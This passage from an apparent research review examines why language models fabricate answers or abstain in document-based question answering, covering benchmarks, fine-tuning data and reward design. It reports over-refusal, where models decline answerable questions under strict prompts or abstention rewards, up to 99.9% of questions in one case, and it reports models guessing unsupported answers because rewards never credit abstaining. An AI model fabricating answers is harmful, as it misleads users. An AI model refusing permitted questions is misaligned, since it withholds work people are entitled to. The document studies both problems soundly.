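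Size doesn't explain why fabrication rates differ. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the rate was 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and that a model's family predicts it better than its size. That is plausible, but he did not examine training data. Rates also vary within families; the rate was 1% for GLM 4.5 and 16% for GLM 4.7.

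### Temperature

*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks each next token. At 0, it always picks the most probable one. Roig argues against developers' common practice of setting it to 0 in the hope of keeping answers factual. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, one of the three higher settings produced less fabrication than 0.

I don't think that figure supports his conclusion, because it compares a temperature of 0 with the best of three higher settings. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time. In Roig's data, one of them was best 53% of the time, and 0 was best in the other 47%, nearly twice the 25% expected by chance. The best setting seems to vary from model to model, and the effect is usually small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures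 was about 2 points.

A better reason to avoid temperature 0 is that some models get stuck repeating themselves on long inputs. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 hit the output limit on 2.59% of questions at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B hit it on 14% of questions at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1.

### Questions about things newer than the documents

Models can't use memory to answer questions about invented facts. The DECLINECRAFT benchmark, which Thakur and colleagues released in October 2026, allows answers that draw on memory, so it tests models under the both-sources rule.

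The researchers saved 2,642 pages of the Minecraft wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025 and split them into 11,612 passages for the system to search. They drew 700 answerable questions from these pages and 300 unanswerable ones from another 170 pages created after that date.

Each question follows a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. The scenario comes from the old pages, so the search tends to return passages on the right subject that lack the new fact. These passages make the test harder. Removing the scenarios raised the average rate of correct abstention for ten models from 50.9% to 57.4%.

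Some models might have learned about the newer items in training, so Thakur and colleagues asked the unanswerable questions without any passages. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. It was probably guessing from older rules of the game. No model with an unknown training date scored higher, so the researchers found no sign that any of them had seen the new pages.

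The researchers tested 27 models. Thirteen of these can either reason at length before answering or reply directly, and were tested both ways, for a total of 40 configurations. In the table, "one search" means the model received five passages.

| Average over 40 configurations | No search (%) | One search (%) | Up to two further searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
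| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| Answerable: attempted an answer | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

Without any passages, Llama 3.3 70B answered that copper horse armor gives 8 points, twice the real figure. It abstained after one search returned passages on the leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

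After the first search, the models abstained more on unanswerable questions and less on answerable ones, so the search improved their judgement and didn't just make them more cautious. The signal detection measure *d′*, calculated from these averages, is 0.37 without a search and 2.09 with one.

### Further searches and extra passages

In the last column of the table, the model first classified its five passages as sufficient or insufficient. If they were classified as insufficient, the model wrote up to five follow-up questions, and the program searched again. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations and rose significantly in none, while average accuracy rose by less than a point.

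One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off date. With no passages, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it retrieved the page on Magma Cubes, treated "Sulfur Cube" as another name for them, and listed their three sizes.

Extra text seems to explain part of the drop. Across 11 models, average correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searches. The instructions may explain some of the rest. The model had to report whether its passages were sufficient and what else to look for, but not whether the question could be answered at all.

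More elaborate searches had a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues had one model rewrite the query and another reorder the results by relevance. Together, these steps lowered correct abstention for all 12 models tested, from an average of 54.7% to 49.8%, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 71.4%. Passages that match the question more closely may be easier to mistake for an answer, but the study doesn't test that explanation directly.

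### Model size, release date and reasoning

Models differed far more from one another than any change to the search made them differ from themselves. These results are for one search.

| Model | Unanswerable: abstained (%) | Answerable: attempted (%) | Answerable: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 87.7 | 78.7 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 83.3 | 95.7 | 69.5 |
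| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 73.7 | 96.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3 | 95.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3 | 97.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, without reasoning | 36.0 | 99.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0 | 99.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 13.0 | 99.4 | 72.0 |

Gemma 4 31B had the best balance between abstaining and attempting an answer, but it had an advantage because the researchers also used it to vet the questions. If it wrongly marked an unanswerable question as answerable from the old pages, that question was left out of the test.

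Larger models were more accurate but no better at abstaining. Among the 20 open-weight models, total parameters had a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy and −0.24 with correct abstention, the latter not statistically significant. Release date had no significant correlation with abstention either (−0.16 across all 27 models). These samples are too small to rule out a modest relationship.

The result for release date also depends on how the scorer treats premise denials, where a model declines to answer by claiming that the item doesn't exist. If these counted as abstentions, newer models would do better, with a significant correlation of 0.47. Newer models decline more often, but many of them do it through premise denials. The Qwen3.5 models abstained on 35.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69.7% for Command A, an older model. Counting premise denials as well raises the rates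 to 73.9% for the Qwen3.5 models and 72.0% for Command A.

Without a search, turning on reasoning also lowered correct abstention, by an average of 14 points across the 13 models that allow both modes. The drop was significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. Just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the rest became answers. If denials counted as abstentions, the average drop would disappear.

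With one search, the average effect of reasoning was close to zero because the six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points and the other seven lost an average of 11.6. A developer therefore can't assume that reasoning will help or hurt a particular model.

A model can also answer a question after its own reasoning has identified it as unanswerable. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models maths problems with a fault, such as a missing condition, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. On the harder of two problem sets, the models abstained on 17% to 54% of the faulty problems.

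The researchers then interrupted the reasoning in the failed cases and asked for an answer. Where a model had reasoned in circles until it ran out of space, it correctly answered "I don't know" at least once on more than half of the problems. That measure is generous, because a model got many chances per problem. But a simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could also tell faulty problems from sound ones, in most cases with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. At least in maths, the models seem to have had the information they needed to abstain but not used it.

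### Passages on the right subject without the answer

Search systems usually rank passages by relevance, but a relevant passage may still lack the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is relevant, but it doesn't name a laboratory.

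*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring *sufficiency*, and calls a context sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The labeller doesn't need to know the correct answer. An outdated leaflet with the wrong gate fee is therefore sufficient for a question about the fee, but a context with two conflicting fees and no way to choose between them is insufficient.

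Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition, given instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs. A simpler method, which searches the context for the reference answer, matched on 81%.

Of these 115 contexts, people labelled 52 as insufficient. Models from 2024 responded to them as follows:

| Model | Correct answer (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong answer (%) |
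|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |

Under the document-only rule, correct answers from outside the document also count as failures, which raises GPT-4o's rate from 15% to 38%. With 52 questions, the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 50% runs from 37% to 63%, so most of the differences between these models could be due to chance.

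On larger sets of questions that Gemini labelled, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to memory. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or cases where the passage supplied one step of the reasoning and the model supplied the other. A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these answers, which is a real drawback under the both-sources rule.

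Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less when they receive documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Fewer abstentions were partly the desired result, because every question in their main datasets has a known answer and many of the contexts contained it. The finding therefore may not contradict DECLINECRAFT, where one search made abstention far more common. On DECLINECRAFT's answerable questions, refusals also fell after one search, from 9.4% to 2.7%.

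In a more worrying comparison, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure appears to cover a whole dataset, and the second only the questions for which the search didn't find enough information, which are probably harder. The rise therefore doesn't show how much harm the insufficient context did by itself.

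### What the prompt tells the model to do

DECLINECRAFT's usual prompt lets a model use its own knowledge and gives it a sentence to use when it must decline. Thakur and colleagues also tested nine configurations with the stricter prompt from RefusalBench, which limits the model to the supplied text. In this test, each question came with one passage.

Under the strict prompt, models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the usual prompt.

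Many of those extra refusals were correct under the strict prompt's document-only rule. The search retrieved the source passage for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the rule had to decline a large share of the rest. The configurations that declined the most must also have refused some questions that their passage did answer. To separate the two kinds of refusal, a tester has to record whether the supplied passage contained the answer.

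Models can also abstain simply because they are offered the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three models sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every question had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

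Ling and colleagues repeated the questions on which models had abstained, this time without the option to abstain. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that they could have answered the first time. But guessing would score 50%. If a model guesses whenever it can't answer, a score of 66% means that it could answer about a third of the questions. It may have been right to abstain on the other two thirds.

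The extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, and the researchers did not test open questions about documents. Still, many document tests, including RIKER, tell the model what to reply when the information is missing. This instruction may increase both correct abstentions and false refusals.

### Why rates from different tests can't be ranked

Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B was among the seven best models in Roig's study at 32,000 tokens and the best at 200,000. In DECLINECRAFT it came last, abstaining on 13% of the unanswerable questions after one search.

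The treatment of premise denials probably explains much of this reversal. In RIKER, the right reply to a question about a person who isn't in the documents is "Unknown", which a model can give without stating whether the person exists. DECLINECRAFT requires an answer in ordinary prose. Qwen3-Next often answers that the item isn't in the game, and Thakur and colleagues count that as a failure.

Gemini 3 Flash abstained on 71% of DECLINECRAFT's unanswerable questions, but the Google product that runs on it answered 98% of the canary trials in the comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues. The canary questions were about established facts, and most of the product's answers to them were true. DECLINECRAFT's unanswerable questions were about Minecraft items too new for the model to have learned. The product also has its own search and instructions, so the two tests didn't cover quite the same system.

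Studies also measure the rate differently. Roig reports each model's rate at its best temperature, whereas Thakur and colleagues use a temperature of 0 wherever the model allows it. Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations, so a true answer from memory doesn't raise their rate. The same behaviour can therefore produce a 7% rate in one study and a 30% rate in another. Rates are comparable only between models that answered the same questions with the same prompt, documents and scoring.

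Roig tested no proprietary models, and the proprietary models in DECLINECRAFT are smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Someone considering a company's largest proprietary model would therefore have to run one of these tests on it, preferably with their own documents.

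## How training data teaches a model to answer without support

Models with similar reading ability can differ greatly in how often they make up answers, and Roig suspected that their training accounts for the difference. Other researchers have changed the training examples, or the scoring used in training, and measured how the model's behaviour changes. Their work points to four causes. The training questions may all have answers. The training answers may be missing from the accompanying text. The examples may exercise the model's memory rather than its reading. Or the scoring may never give credit for abstaining.

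Most of these experiments use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which each example pairs an input with a *target*, the response the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to make each target more probable. In grounded question answering, the target is either an answer or an abstention.

### Every training question has an answer

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of leaflets, each paired with a question it answers. None of the target responses is an abstention. Each example raises the probability of its target response, which slightly lowers the probability of alternatives such as "The leaflet does not say."

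A simple case shows where this leads. Let *a* be the share of targets that are abstentions, and suppose the model can't tell which questions call for one, so it abstains with the same probability *p* on all of them. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. The part that depends on whether to abstain is, on average:

loss = −*a* ln *p* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *p*)

This loss is lowest when *p* = *a*, so a model trained on 10% abstentions learns to abstain 10% of the time. If the training data has no abstentions (*a* = 0), the loss is −ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* = 0. A model that starts out abstaining on 20% of questions then has a loss of 0.22, and can reduce it to 0.01 by abstaining on 1%.

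A real model takes the question and the document as input, so it can learn to answer some inputs more often than others. Training only on answerable questions doesn't teach it to treat unanswerable ones differently, although this doesn't guarantee that it will answer them, because the training data contain none.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed how much the placement of abstentions matters. They used trivia questions without documents, and first measured which ones Llama 2 7B tended to get wrong. They then fine-tuned it on three versions of the data:

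- **Answers only:** every target was the correct answer. The model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- **Matched abstentions:** the target was "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions. The model abstained more as the test questions became less familiar.
- **Random abstentions:** the data had just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions. The model abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

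The last result is what the formula predicts for a model with no way to tell which questions call for an abstention.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, ran a similar test with retrieved text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 worked examples, written by a stronger model, of searching Wikipedia and answering a question. The test questions all have known answers, but answering them requires combining facts from several pages, and the search can fail to find those facts.

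| Abstentions among the training targets | Test questions declined (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 52.5 | 36.6 |
| 20% | 13.1 | 51.2 | 35.7 |
| 30% | 10.7 | 50.5 | 38.8 |

The model never declined to answer when its training data contained no abstentions. When 10% of the data were abstentions, it declined about as often as the formula predicts, and nearly all of those abstentions replaced wrong answers. Raising the share to 30% had no further effect, which the formula doesn't predict.

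Zhang, Fan and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning alone struggles to teach a model when to abstain. The flat abstention rate is weak evidence for that, because a model that had learned to judge its search results would abstain whenever the search failed, whatever the share of such examples in training. Better evidence is that, even in the best case, the model answered more than a third of the questions wrongly.

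*AbstentionBench* found a related weakness in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, but correct abstentions dropped sharply on questions about a context that lacks a necessary detail, like the hut price. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the training data contained few such questions, but it didn't test this by retraining the model with more of them. Onami and colleagues came closer to that test with JDocQA.

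### The target answer is not in the input

A training example can also demonstrate the failure itself. Suppose the input is the Mount Fuji leaflet, the question is "How high is Mount Fuji?", and the target is "3,776 m". The leaflet doesn't give the height, so the model can only recall it or, if it doesn't know it, learn to answer such questions with a number of metres.

Such examples can get into training data by accident. The person writing the target may know the height and add it. A program may cut a long document to fit the model's input limit and lose the page that has the answer. Converting a document to plain text may drop a chart that the target depends on. In the last two cases, the original document fully supports the target, so a reviewer has to check the target against the exact text that the model receives to find the problem.

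#### What annotators add

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) examined three collections of conversations in which crowdworkers chatted about a topic with a relevant text in front of them. It measured how much they said that was not in the text. Two linguists checked 200 training responses from each collection against the text, along with 200 test responses from each of three models fine-tuned on that collection.

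| Collection | Written by people (%) | GPT-2 (%) | DoHA (%) | CTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

The figures are the shares of responses with any content that the text doesn't support. They are less alarming than they look, because over half of the unsupported human responses expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience, as people do when they chat. Someone writing answers about a trail leaflet would have less reason to do that. The rest included facts from outside the text, some true and some false.

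The models usually added more unsupported content than the people whose responses they learned from, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. CTRL's developers had designed it to stay close to the text and avoid personal remarks. However, 42% of its responses on that dataset were supported by the text but failed as conversation, often because they copied large parts of it.

This means flawed data can't be the whole explanation. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including the random sampling used to generate responses, but didn't test them separately. They also didn't train the same models on cleaned data, so the study doesn't show how much cleaning would help.

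#### Removing the passage on purpose

Some developers deliberately leave the answer out of the supplied documents. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about one fixed collection, such as a company's own documents. They compare this to an open-book exam for which the student has also studied.

Each RAFT training example has a question, several *distractor* passages that don't help answer it, and a target that reasons step by step and quotes its source. A share *P* of the examples also include the source passage in the input. The rest omit it, but their targets still give the answer. The stated purpose of omitting it is to make the model memorise answers as well as read them from the input.

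The full method worked well on the five test sets in the main comparison. All three rows below use Llama 2 7B, and the last three columns show results for writing code from software documentation.

| Training and test | PubMedQA (%) | HotpotQA (%) | HuggingFace (%) | Torch Hub (%) | TensorFlow Hub (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without documents, tested without them | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
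| Trained without documents, tested with them | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

A model trained only on questions and answers often did worse when it received documents, presumably because it had never practised using them. RAFT fixed that, but much of its gain came from parts of the method other than practice with documents. Without step-by-step reasoning in the target answers, for example, its score on HotpotQA fell from 35.3% to 25.6%.

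To test whether removing the source passage from some training examples helps, Zhang, Patil and colleagues varied *P*, the share of examples that keep it, on three sets of general questions. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the set, so for one set it was best never to remove the passage. Every test question came with its source passage and four distractors. The results therefore show that leaving the passage out of some training examples can improve answers when it is present at test time. They don't show what the model does when the passage is absent, and the study didn't test abstention.

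RAFT's aim is sensible under a both-sources rule, because a model that has studied the company's documents can still help when the search misses the right page. Under a document-only rule, however, the same examples teach the model to answer without support from the supplied document. Taken literally, the method also teaches it to quote passages it can't see, because the target answer keeps its quotation when the source is removed. A reader would naturally take that quotation as proof that the document supports the answer.

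### The target is new to the model, or already familiar

RAFT trains a model to memorise facts that may be new to it. Researchers have long suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know might teach it to make things up more generally. In studies of this idea, models recall facts without a document, so the results apply only indirectly to grounded question answering.

#### Learning new facts

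In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on data with different shares of unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if, before fine-tuning, the model never gave the right answer under ten different prompts, either as its most probable answer or in 16 random samples for each prompt.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on a separate set of questions fell in nearly a straight line:

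accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *known* − 8.3 × *unknown*

Here *known* is the share of the whole training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *unknown* is the equivalent share for unknown facts. Stopping training after 5 to 10 passes through the data avoided most of the harm, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. When the researchers trained the model on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on test facts that it had reliably known before training was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

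Kang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to questions it can't answer with a "blind guess", the mix of responses that best fits the unfamiliar training questions as a group. In one multiple-choice experiment, the target answers were half B and half C for unfamiliar questions, and evenly spread from A to D for familiar ones. The model chose B or C more often as the test questions became less familiar. If the same happens with documents, a model whose difficult training examples always gave a confident figure will give a confident figure for the hut price.

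The most recent of these studies challenges the idea that models lose accuracy on known facts because they practise stating unknown ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the researchers trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed near 96%.

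They then taught the model invented places and the countries they were in. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4. Both sets trained the model to state facts it didn't know, so if that practice were the cause, the drops should have been similar.

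Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference as interference between similar entries in the model's memory. In their simplified account, learning a new fact changes the model's score for an answer to an old question by:

change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the old and new subjects

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for similar names, including Milan. A random code overlaps very little with Milan, so learning a fact about the code does little damage. When the researchers tested names that mixed realistic parts with random ones, accuracy fell steadily as the overlap increased.

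One remedy, *self-distillation*, penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. It cut the loss of old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, also protected the old facts, but the model learned almost none of the new ones.

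These results don't rule out the blind guess. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on facts the model knew before fine-tuning, whereas Kang and colleagues looked at questions it couldn't answer, so both effects may be real. For grounded question answering, the interference result mainly means that a model's answers from memory may become less reliable after fine-tuning. It doesn't show that the model will answer from memory more often.

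#### Documents that repeat what the model knows

The opposite problem arises when the document contains only familiar facts. Suppose a training leaflet does give the height of Mount Fuji. A model can produce the target "3,776 m" by reading the leaflet or by recalling the height from memory, and training rewards both equally. If the leaflet instead gives the height as 2,900 m and the target is "2,900 m", the model has to read the leaflet to produce the target.

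Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, built a training set of such false documents from trivia questions. They did this in three steps:

1. A model writes 24 pairs of documents and answers for each question, many of them false.
2. It removes the pairs whose answer is correct in the real world.
3. It removes the pairs whose document doesn't support the answer, and keeps the best remaining pair for each question.

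One question lists novels by Shirley Conran and asks who wrote them. The invented document credits them to Judy Blume, so the target answer is "Judy Blume".

The researchers trained T5-3B, an older Google model, on the finished set of 19,327 examples and tested it on six other sets of questions with documents. Its average F1 score was 65.7. The same model scored 62.4 when trained on the original trivia set, which is about four times as large, and 63.6 when trained on 19,327 examples with *true* documents written by the same method. Machine-written documents therefore helped a little, and making them false helped more.

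These scores measure whether the model finds answers that are in the document, not how often it makes up an answer when the document has none. Every question in the set has an answer, so training on it alone gives a model no practice at abstaining. Some targets also probably lacked support in their own documents despite the filtering, since an entailment classifier gave the examples an average support score of 0.77 out of 1.

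### The reward never pays for abstaining

Many models also go through *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses to a question, a program gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An abstention therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

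#### When abstaining pays

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) gave the model a reward of 1 for answering correctly or for abstaining on an unanswerable question. Wrong answers and abstentions on answerable questions received 0.

Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, a question has probability *s* of being unanswerable. If it is answerable, the model's guess is right with probability *q*.

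- Guessing earns (1 − *s*)*q* on average, because the question must have an answer and the guess must be right.
- Abstaining earns *s* on average, because it pays only if the question is unanswerable.

Abstaining is better when *s* > (1 − *s*)*q*, which rearranges to:

***s* > *q* / (1 + *q*)**

If a guess would be right half the time on answerable questions, abstaining scores higher on average only when the question is more than 33% likely to be unanswerable. That threshold is 47% if guesses on answerable questions would be right 90% of the time, and 9% if they would be right 10% of the time. If training contains no unanswerable questions, even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

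The value of *s* can vary from question to question. Suppose 10% of the questions in the training data have missing information. A model that is good at spotting this will have an *s* close to 100% for those questions. A model that can't spot it will have an *s* of 10% for every question, and will gain from abstaining only when its guess would be right less than 11% of the time.

#### The hallucination tax

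Shi and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, not documents. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary number. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and found 87% of them sound. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems made all four models tested abstain less. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the abstention rate on one set of unsolvable word problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after. The researchers call this decline the *hallucination tax*. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones.

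| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, ordinary training (%) | Declined, 10% unsolvable in training (%) | School maths accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, 10% unsolvable in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 80 | 80 |

The three larger models improved greatly but lost 2 to 5 points on school maths. On a harder set of 40 competition problems, the four models lost 3 to 10 points. The losses grew with the share of unsolvable problems in the training data. When these made up half of the data, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B across the solvable tests fell from about 55% to 45%.

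The smallest model hardly learned to abstain when trained on the 10% mix, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. This fits the formula's prediction for a model that is poor at spotting missing information. At a share of 30%, abstaining is the better choice wherever the model's guess would be right less than 43% of the time. The study didn't test whether this explains the result.

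These accuracy figures may understate the harm, because they don't count false refusals. If a model abstains on a solvable problem it would otherwise have got wrong, its accuracy stays the same.

The evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects has a similar gap. After training with 10% unsolvable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. But the answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored just as well.

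#### Reasoning training in general

*AbstentionBench* found a similar loss on a much wider range of questions. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Across 20 datasets, reasoning training lowered correct abstention by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy on solvable problems but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

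This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Both models underwent supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, so any effect of a reward was indirect. The Tülu 3 results are more direct evidence because they separate the stages of training. Abstention fell after the final stage, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

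#### Changing the reward

Kang and colleagues showed that the reward can determine whether a model guesses or abstains. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when it lost none. Under the second rule, guessing scores better on average only if the guess is more than 60% likely to be right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

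*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) made the reward depend on the quality of the abstention. About 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. On these, the model earns 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. It loses 1 point for refusing an answerable question, which makes it more reluctant to abstain. If its guesses would be right on half of the answerable questions, even an abstention that earns full marks has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. Under the rule that Shi and colleagues used, that threshold is 33%. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

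Rewarding abstention can also teach a model to decline almost every question. In the search experiments by Zhang, Fan and colleagues, a reward of 0.05 for any abstention led a model without earlier fine-tuning to decline 99.9% of questions. The model was probably wrong so often at first that declining was the easiest way to get any reward. Once it almost always declined, it gave almost no right answers for training to reward.

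A model that had first practised searching and answering coped better:

| Reward for abstaining | Declined (%) | Answered correctly (%) | Answered wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 55.2 | 43.6 |
| 0.2 on every question | 23.9 | 48.8 | 27.3 |
| Higher on questions the model finds harder | 19.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 |

For the last row, the researchers estimated how often an earlier version of the model answered each question correctly. The reward started at about 0.45 for a question that version got right 5% of the time and 0.13 for one it got right half the time. Training then adjusted the reward if the model began to abstain too much or too little. The share of wrong answers was almost the same as with the fixed reward, and the share of right answers was 4 points higher.

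Zhang, Fan and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions without a special reward for abstaining on answerable ones. The effect depended on the model's earlier fine-tuning. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, a model without earlier fine-tuning declined to answer 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. A model that had first had supervised fine-tuning on answers alone declined only 1.8%.

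That model almost never abstained when reinforcement learning began, so there were few abstentions to reward. If a model abstains once in 1,000 responses and generates eight responses per question, fewer than 1% of the unanswerable questions will produce even one abstention. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of model learned to abstain when every abstention received a reward of 0.2. But if a developer adds unanswerable questions only during reinforcement learning, the earlier fine-tuning may largely cancel their effect.

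## The same models fine-tuned with and without unanswerable questions

The most direct way to find out how training on unanswerable questions affects a model is to fine-tune two copies of it, one with those questions and one without. Onami and colleagues did this with nine text models on JDocQA, their set of questions about Japanese public documents. All nine models were public by September 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do. The comparison within each pair is still useful because both versions start from the same weights.

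### The documents and questions

JDocQA has 11,600 questions on 5,504 PDF files, mostly pamphlets, slides and reports from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. Forty-three annotators wrote two to four questions per document without using AI tools. The questions are yes/no, factoid (asking for a name or similar fact), numerical or open-ended, and each type includes some that the document can't answer. The target answer for these is always the same Japanese phrase, meaning "not mentioned in the text".

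The *Dataset Card for JDocQA* shows one of these items. The text is an outline of a safety manual for tanker drivers delivering fuel, and the question asks what to do after discovering an overflow. The outline has an entry for overflows but no procedure. The question is realistic, and the text contains a tempting wrong answer, like the hut price in the Mount Fuji leaflet. Calling it unanswerable is debatable, because the entry mentions "emergency measures" and "notification", and a model that repeated those words would be marked wrong.

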